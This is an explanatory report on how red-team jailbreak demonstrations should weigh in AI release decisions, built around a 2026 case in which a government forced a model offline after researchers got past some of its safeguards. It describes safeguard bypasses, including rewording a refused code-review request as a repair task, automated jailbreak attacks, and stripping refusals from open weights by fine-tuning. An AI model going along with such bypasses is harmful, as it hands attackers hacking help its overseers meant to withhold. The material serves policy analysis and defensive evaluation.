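# Evidentiary standards for turning red-team demonstrations into AI release decisions

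## Release decisions and the evidence behind them

A release decision is the choice to release an AI model, release it with limits, delay it or withdraw it. The company that built the model usually decides, though governments sometimes intervene. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm or evade its safeguards in order to find weaknesses. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, divides the work into four steps. First, the organisers pick a team and set its objectives. Second, the team writes attack prompts and enters them into the model. Third, it works out which prompts produced harmful outputs. Finally, the company acts on the findings, for instance by adding a filter.

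Red teams nearly always obtain a demonstration, meaning one documented case of a model producing a harmful output or action. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Late in 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a government-commissioned research review, reported that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Hardly any model would reach the public if one demonstration were enough to block a release, and red-teaming would have no bearing on releases if a demonstration could never block one. The dispute is over what else a decision-maker needs to know before a demonstration should block a release.

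### Forms of release

"Release" covers several different acts, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) arrange by how much access outsiders get in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company can keep a model entirely to itself. It can let people use the model through an app or website, or let other software send it requests through a programming interface (API). It can let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Or it can make the model open-weight by publishing its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

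Companies also choose who gets access to a model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

A developer can delay a model's release without shelving the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend full publication of the weights where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, a restricted or staged release where it is tolerable only with precautions, and suspension where a model crosses a red line. Their example of staging is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled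 settings. Z.AI then widened access and provided an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

These choices differ a good deal in how easily a company can reverse them. It can end a delay at any time, and it can release a closed model's weights later. While a model runs on its own servers, the company can tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it suspended Fable 5 after a US government order. Users keep whatever they have already obtained, but further access stops. A company cannot cut off access to open weights once it has released them. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere or keep one on a private disk.

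This asymmetry affects when the evidence has to be ready. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, argues that a few months at somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a closed model if misuse is unlikely, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards once a slow study is finished. The argument fails for open weights because nobody can roll back their release, so evidence that arrives after publication can only inform the next one.

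### What the model can do and what users can get from it

A model acquires most of its abilities in training, and many of them can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a program for its owner to repair can also find it for an attacker to exploit. Developers therefore add safeguards to limit misuse. They train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and they run other safeguards around it on the company's servers. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Access checks establish who the user is, and monitoring looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Each safeguard sometimes fails, so developers combine several, a practice known as defence in depth.

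What a model can do and what its users can get from it are separate questions that call for different tests. To learn what a model can do, researchers remove its safeguards. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, for example, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices in a laboratory access to models without safety classifiers. To learn what users can get, testers leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them, usually by looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses them. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide class of harmful behaviours, is more serious than a narrow one, which unlocks a specific behaviour.

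Testing a model's abilities or its safeguards alone is not enough. A dangerous ability may be acceptable if the safeguards are sound, and a leaky safeguard may be acceptable if nothing very dangerous is behind it. Some leaks are intended to be harmless. Anthropic, for example, describes setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign, as a margin of safety around the harmful ones. A tester who gets past such a block has to establish whether they reached something dangerous or only the margin.

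Safeguards can also change between the test and the release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon staff and outside specialists, found that an unreleased model gave non-experts material help in planning radiological attacks. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. When the team repeated the test, the results no longer exceeded the limits it had set beforehand. The first result was a good reason not to release the original model, but a much weaker reason to hold back the repaired version.

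Many developers organise release decisions around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies will not release a model that crosses a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds and specify the protections required at each.

For open-weight models, the two questions are nearly the same. The released weights include the model's trained refusals, but not the classifiers, access checks and monitoring that run on the developer's servers. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo those refusals. Tse and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it through further training, not by how it behaves at release.

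### From a picked lock to a measured risk

Suppose a locksmith opens a new front-door lock in two minutes while its maker watches. The maker now knows that the lock can fail. Whether to take it off the market depends on how many burglars have the locksmith's skill, whether the others would just break a window, whether the house has an alarm, and what is inside. The same lock might be fine on a garden shed but unacceptable on a pharmacy's drug cabinet.

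The comparison makes AI models look safer than they are in one respect. Each burglar has to learn to pick locks, whereas a jailbreak may be a piece of text that anyone can copy once it is public. Tse and colleagues point out that when a model's weights are open, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. An attack that requires an expert today may require no expertise next month, so the need for an expert is only short-term reassurance.

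Two ideas turn the questions about the lock into something researchers can study. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task that comes from using the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

If 10 in 100 people complete a task with ordinary tools, and 15 in 100 complete it when they also have the model, U is 1.5. If nobody can do the task without the model but somebody can with it, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning sign, because the model has made an incapable attacker capable.

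Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. It depends on uplift, but also on how many people would try, what other tools they already have and how well society can defend itself. A model that doubles a novice's chance of success might add very little risk if equally helpful models are already free to download, while a model that gives a skilled and determined group a slight advantage could add more. Estimating marginal risk requires a baseline, which is a description of the world without the release, and people disagree about which baseline is right.

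### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about a release comes in four main forms. The simplest is a demonstration. An uplift study is an experiment comparing people who have the model with people who have only other tools. A realistic-attacker trial tests the model with participants, resources, time and goals like those of the feared attackers. A record of actual misuse documents what people have done with a model after its release.

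| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | Usual cost and time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Can anyone get this harmful result from the model at all? | Hours to days; feasible on a small budget | No comparison with what people could do without the model |
| Uplift study | Do people do better with the model than with other tools alone? | Weeks to months, plus preparation; a large one can cost over $1 million | Small samples, and harmless tasks standing in for harmful ones |
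| Realistic-attacker trial | Could the attackers we fear succeed with it? | Usually months; harder to stage than an ordinary uplift study, with no standard price | Suitable participants are scarce, and the worst attacks have to stay on paper |
| Record of actual misuse | Has anyone used it to do harm? | Continuous monitoring; available only after release | Incomplete, and little help with rare disasters |

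Some evidence takes far more work to produce than other evidence, which affects what is available when a company has to decide on a release. When Fable 5 came out, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute said that his team had built a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours and extended it to some multi-step tasks in two more days (SiliconANGLE, 2026). As Vaccaro and colleagues complain, red-teaming tends to end once harmful content appears, before anyone has asked whether a person could use that content or could have found it with a search engine.

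Answering those further questions takes much longer. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone, and followed them through eight weeks of laboratory sessions. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so its results described a generation of models that newer ones were already replacing.

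Even expensive tests can give uncertain results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that participants in the comparison group may use AI tools at home or see AI-written answers in ordinary search results. Either would make the model look less helpful than it is. Poorly chosen incentives can also distort the results, since a student with little reason to persist is a poor substitute for someone determined to cause harm.

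Realistic-attacker trials are meant to fix that last problem. The Amazon study partly fixed it. Its 527 participants had some scientific education but were not experts, and each received a profile of an imagined attacker, a target and a limited budget. Specialists then graded their plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Nobody carried out a plan, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have happened. The participants were also role-playing. Trials with teams of real experts would come closer to the most worrying cases, but METR expects them to be substantially harder to run.

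Records of actual misuse involve no role-play, and for common harms such as fraud they may be the best evidence there is. But they depend on somebody noticing the harm, connecting it to a model and reporting it. Ziosi and colleagues note that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and are poorly integrated with one another. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see most of its use. A lack of recorded misuse is therefore weak evidence of safety, and waiting for such records would be indefensible when the harm is a catastrophe that would happen only once.

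### The two possible errors

A decision-maker working from red-team evidence can mistakenly block a release that was safe enough or permit one that was not. The first error withholds a useful tool, including from people who would have used it for defence. The second gives a dangerous tool to people who would misuse it, perhaps permanently. Requiring stronger evidence of danger before blocking a release makes the first error rarer and the second more common, while requiring stronger evidence of safety before releasing does the reverse.

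Better evidence can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, but gathering it takes time, during which either the release is delayed or people are exposed to the possible danger. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Vaccaro and colleagues hold that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, although how much worse surely depends on the harm and on whether the release can be reversed.

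The usual compromise between releasing a model and withholding it is to release it with limits. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. They did this without waiting for proof that the danger was real. Developers can still be too strict or too lenient under this compromise, but the errors now affect individual requests rather than the whole model. A stricter classifier stops more attackers but also blocks more programmers doing routine work.

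## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced a widely used commercial AI model offline for the first time. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, three days earlier. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of its safeguards, and officials feared that hostile foreign users would exploit it. Anthropic restored the model on July 1 with a stricter filter. The Amazon demonstration is the only technical evidence for the withdrawal that has become public, and it is known only through second-hand accounts.

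### Anthropic's warnings about Mythos

Anthropic itself had done a good deal to cause the government's alarm. In April 2026 the company introduced Mythos, a model it considered too skilled at hacking for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos could find unknown flaws even in code that specialists had studied for decades, and could link several flaws into a complete attack by itself. Anthropic offered it to 12 companies under a programme called Project Glasswing, and later to some 40 more, so that they could fix their software before attackers found the same flaws.

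Officials came to distrust the way Anthropic handled this access. The administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 appeared.

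With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to sell Mythos-class abilities to the general public without the hacking capabilities. The model's safeguards diverted requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's launch-day article *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

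The company also maintains that the government explicitly approved the release. An administration official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway.

### Three days on the market

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic first about the Amazon researchers' finding. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated matter. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

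Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House also asked the NSA to examine the findings, and the agency concluded that users could remove the safeguards.

Accounts of June 12 conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source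 close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Both sides may be partly right. Amodei did resist requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Declining to withdraw a model is different from declining to repair it, but an official who wanted the model down at once might not have cared about the difference.

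At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a government licence before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

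### What the Amazon researchers did

Descriptions of the Amazon report come mainly from two readers, Anthropic and Katie Moussouris. Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security, sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, and read the report at Anthropic's request. Her Luta Security essay, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, gives the fuller account.

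The researchers gathered open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and wrote new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models to repair the code, Fable 5 complied. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several more steps, some of them manual. In *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that such scripts could be developed into proofs of concept, which show that an attacker could exploit a flaw. The report described no new flaws in real software.

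Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Programmers need a model that can find a bug, fix it and check the fix, and she saw no way to remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. But Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that the model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, so an attacker might use the same approach to locate weaknesses. Moussouris's own descriptions also differ slightly. Her essay denies that the researchers bypassed a guardrail, but she told the Washington Examiner that they were trying to bypass one to make the underlying Mythos model find vulnerabilities. The simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is that the researchers were aiming for Mythos's abilities and got something more modest.

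Anthropic gives a similar account. Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code demonstrating how to exploit one. The company then gave the same tasks to weaker models:

| Result in the Amazon report | Models that reproduced it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Identifying the vulnerabilities | Many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
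| Demonstrating the one exploit | Every model tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

The list includes Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, so the exploit can't have required much skill. It also includes Kimi K2.7, which is beyond the reach of any American order because it is open-weight and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it published no success rates or numbers of attempts. Still, outsiders with the report could easily check the claim, since most of the listed models were on public sale.

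Many security specialists found the claim believable without seeing the report. On June 14 Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. By the next day about 100 people had signed, including employees of Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos. The signatories argued that other models could review code in the same way and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. The letter is therefore good evidence of what rival models can do and what defenders need, but it can't confirm what Amazon found.

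### The government's argument

Officials explained themselves through letters, interviews and social media posts, and never set out a complete case. Put together, their statements amount to this argument:

1. Mythos 5 is so good at hacking that the general public should not have it.
2. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards.
3. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards.
4. Anyone who copied their method could therefore use Mythos 5's hacking ability.
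5. Fable 5 therefore had to come down until Anthropic fixed the problem.

Anthropic had supplied the first two steps itself by saying for months that the public should not have Mythos and by openly describing Fable 5 as the same model with stronger safeguards. In the post summarised by Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He reasoned that if Anthropic was right about the weapon, a bypass that let people use it could hardly be minor. He also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

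This argument also answers Anthropic's best-known objection. The company warned that a rule requiring recalls over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, because testers can jailbreak every model. But an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level set by Mythos. A rule that applied only at that level would not have affected the rest of the industry.

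The officials' strongest argument was that on June 12 they had a method that worked on simple examples and no way of knowing how much further it would go. Anthropic could switch a closed model back on after a check, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. On that reasoning, a short pause would do little harm compared with the attack it might prevent. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access rather than dismissing the problem as isolated. White House officials described export controls as a last resort, and one said that "our hands were tied".

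The White House may have had a second motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Semafor, Albergotti's outlet, also reported a suspicion that such a group had already used the Amazon jailbreak. Actual use by a hostile group would have been much stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

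### From "bypassed" to "exposed"

The claim about Mythos's abilities is fairly well supported, although some of Anthropic's defenders disputed it. The open letter called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Joshua Saxe, a signatory, told Reuters that Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding security bugs, but only an incremental advance on models already available. Kahn notes, however, that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability. Even an incremental advance can matter if it lets a model carry out an attack rather than only help with one. Anthropic also can't easily make the letter's argument itself, because it still describes Mythos 5 as better at hacking than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

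Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic had placed several layers of safeguards between that model and Fable 5 users. It also kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. A user who gets one request past a classifier has not necessarily defeated the other safeguards.

The researchers got past one of Fable 5's refusals by rewording the request, after which the model did much of the same work. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards should have blocked this under their own rules, but places the behaviour in the classifiers' margin of safety rather than among the harmful requests. Moussouris would not call it a bypass. That disagreement is mostly about the word "bypass", and the government's case depends less on the word than on the next step in the argument.

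The published evidence does not support that step from "bypassed" to "exposed". Mythos was alarming because it could find unknown flaws in well-studied code and chain them into complete attacks. Moussouris describes the report as involving known or planted flaws and a good deal of human work. Stamos told Axios, for *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. He said nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, and Amazon did not claim otherwise. If Haiku 4.5 can produce the same exploit, producing it is not evidence that a user has reached Mythos's special abilities.

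Fox Business went much further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. No published technical account supports this. The other companies may have found something worse than Amazon did, but their findings remain unknown.

Anthropic's replication also has a limit. It shows that the tasks in the report were easy, and easy tasks can't distinguish a model with exceptional abilities from an ordinary one. It doesn't show whether the same method would have worked on harder code, where Fable 5 would have outperformed its rivals, or whether the remaining safeguards would have stopped it.

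Testers could have checked whether the bypass exposed the dangerous ability by using it on Fable 5 to attempt tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other public models can't. Success would have shown that it did, and repeated failure by a capable team would have been good evidence that it didn't. Anthropic states flatly that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither Anthropic nor the government describes such a test.

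The demonstration justified an urgent investigation, and perhaps a brief pause during it, but it did not establish the danger that officials cited for the withdrawal. Their case would be much stronger if the NSA's review included harder tasks, but the reported conclusion, that users could strip the safeguards away, doesn't show whether it did.

### What counted as a fix

The last step of the argument, that Fable 5 had to be withdrawn until Anthropic fixed the problem, leaves unclear what counted as "fixed" and whether the order's scope was justified. The order also covered Mythos 5, although a jailbreak of the public version was a weak reason to take the restricted one away from vetted partners. It named foreign nationals, although an American could have used the same bypass, and it became a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

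The shutdown disrupted people outside the dispute. Developers' automated work stopped partway through, and companies rushed to switch to other models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The models that had reproduced Amazon's results stayed online during the shutdown.

Officials gave different conditions for lifting the controls. Sacks wanted the jailbreak patched. Another official told Axios on the first night that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps in a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could meet only the demand for a patch, because it did not control the government's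 defences and no developer knows how to build perfect safeguards.

Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington for talks that seemed to have stalled by June 16. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a partial return, in a letter telling Anthropic that their joint work had produced "significant progress". Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that the letter exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained Mythos 5. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, remained unavailable for a few more days while it awaited approval from the Pentagon and the NSA. There was some logic to restoring Mythos 5 first, since the government knew who its users were.

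Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new technique. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would weaken the model for defenders. The extra false alarms partly support her prediction, though Anthropic did block the behaviour that she thought it could not meaningfully fix.

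Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why Fable 5 had to go offline. Anthropic's account is the only public source for CAISI's judgement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

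The new classifier may not have been the deciding factor. Lutnick's June 30 letter, which DW described from a Reuters report, tied the decision to commitments by Anthropic, including one to proactively detect and address security risks. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

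### What remains unpublished

Neither Amazon nor the government has published the Amazon report. The other companies' warnings, the NSA's review, CAISI's test results and any evidence that a Chinese group used the bypass are also not public. Bloomberg published the June 12 letter on June 16, but the letter contains little reasoning. Freifeld, who saw a copy for Reuters, reported that it warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

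On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing material. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), requested the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order and the "evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

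At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He did not describe the evaluation's methods or results. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that the law did not require such a review. In August a group of senators still complained of a "black-box" process in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) and warned that customers who feared another sudden shutdown might turn to Chinese models.

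## What a single demonstration proves

Both sides of the dispute over Claude Fable 5 argued from the same demonstration, but they disagreed partly about what kind of demonstration it was. The word can mean an alarming screenshot, a test of a model without its safeguards, a prompt that gets past a filter, or a break-in that works from start to finish, and these support different conclusions.

### Outputs, capabilities, safeguards and attacks

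A harmful-looking output proves at most that the model wrote the text. Someone has to check the content to know whether the instructions are even correct. SecurityWeek described how Anthropic examined examples from a researcher who reported getting past Fable 5's refusals. The company concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it was right to check both where the outputs came from and what they contained.

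Proving a dangerous capability requires checking that the model's output works. If a model writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the exploit runs, the model can write exploits of at least that difficulty. Even many failures on other attempts don't disprove this, though they matter to an attacker who needs reliable results. The finding is a reason for stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show that the public can reach the capability, because the test may have run without safeguards. It also doesn't show that the capability is enough for an attack. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI says that two versions, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits. In its tests, neither could carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself.

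A safeguard failure means that the model did something its developer had set it up to refuse. It proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but not how widely or what an attacker would gain. Anthropic distinguishes narrow, universal and minor jailbreaks. All three are safeguard failures, but a minor jailbreak gets only into the classifiers' safety margin and may give an attacker nothing. Anthropic classifies the Amazon researchers' finding as minor.

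A successful complete attack combines the other findings, provided testers use the released model with its safeguards on. It proves that at least one team can get from a harmful goal to a harmful result against at least one target. It doesn't show that a less skilled team could do the same, that a better-defended target would fall, or that the team needed the model at all. Testers can stage such attacks on simulated computer networks, but they can't responsibly stage a biological attack, so biological evidence never includes a complete one.

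A failed attack can also be misleading. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 failed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system. But it got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that came first, so the test gave little evidence of what it could have done to the control system itself.

### What makes a demonstration credible

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single success might be a fluke. A reproducible report gives the number of attempts, the success rate, the exact model version, the safeguards that were running and which model answered. The last is easy to get wrong with Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. An outside team should repeat the test quickly, since a later failure to reproduce it may only mean that the developer has fixed the vulnerability. Fixes can also be hard to verify. After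 the AI Security Institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

Someone qualified also has to check the output. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated attack on three Anthropic models, covering 7,826 harmful requests. The researchers counted a success only when at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, confirmed it. This keeps one judge's quirks from deciding the result, but all five language models could still accept the same confident but wrong answer. Testers can check software by running it, but for chemistry or biology they need a specialist, and specialists sometimes disagree about whether a procedure is dangerous or ordinary industrial practice.

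Testers should also send the request to other models, and to the original model without the jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent each harmful request to the models ten times without a jailbreak. If a model answers the plain request, getting the same answer with an elaborate prompt doesn't show skill or defeat a safeguard. If a cheap public model gives the same answer, the jailbreak has given the attacker little, even if it reveals a weakness in the safeguards.

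Finally, a decision-maker needs to know how much time, money, expertise and inside knowledge the attack required. The automated attack on Anthropic's models obtained 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and more than 1,200 from each of the other two. An attacker model did this without a human expert and usually succeeded after rewriting its prompt once or twice. The same answers would be less worrying if each had taken a specialist a month to obtain.

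### How much a jailbreak should change a decision-maker's mind

Evaluators may learn very little from even a credible jailbreak, because nearly every model has one. There is a theoretical reason to expect jailbreaks to be this common. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

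A jailbreak is useful evidence only if it turns up more often in badly protected models than in well-protected ones. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = chance of the finding if protection is inadequate ÷ chance of the finding if protection is adequate

A decision-maker multiplies the ratio by the starting odds that the model is inadequately protected, so a finding with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They assume that 200 of every 1,000 models are inadequately protected, which gives a starting probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

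| Result of the search (illustrative figures) | Adequately protected models with this result | Inadequately protected models with this result | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | 95% | 99% | 1.04 | 21% |
| Universal jailbreak | 5% | 60% | 12 | 75% |
| No universal jailbreak | 95% | 40% | 0.42 | 10% |
| No narrow jailbreak | 5% | 1% | 0.2 | 5% |

Testers would find a narrow jailbreak in 198 of the 200 inadequately protected models, but also in 760 of the 800 adequate ones, so the existence of a narrow jailbreak alone is almost no evidence that a model is inadequately protected. A universal jailbreak would appear in 120 of the inadequate models and 40 of the adequate ones, so three-quarters of the models with one would be inadequately protected. That is strong evidence, but judging every model with a universal jailbreak inadequate would still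 be wrong for one in four of them.

The likelihood ratio of a successful jailbreak depends on who is searching. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. If the institute's team would also succeed against any adequately protected model, its success has a ratio of about 1, and a universal jailbreak from the institute is no more informative than a narrow one from somebody else. The time the team needed is more informative, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. A better test of protection might therefore be whether a team of known skill can find a universal jailbreak within a fixed time, rather than whether anyone can ever find one.

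A long list of narrow jailbreaks isn't necessarily strong evidence. Many of them may exploit the same weakness, and a patient team can compile a list for almost any model. Counts are more useful for comparing models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that in tests by the bounty company 0DIN, 130 known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because the June suspension cut the testing short. Still, a news story about any one of those 11 could have sounded as alarming as a story about one of the 130.

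### When testers find nothing

A weak test can give good evidence against a model while giving almost none in its favour. In the illustrative table, failing to find a universal jailbreak halves the suspicion from 20% to 10%, but that assumes a search good enough to find one in 60% of inadequately protected models. If a much weaker search found one in only 6% of inadequately protected models and 0.5% of adequately protected ones, a success would be as strong evidence as before, because the ratio is still 12. But a failure would have a ratio of about 0.94 and lower the suspicion only to 19%.

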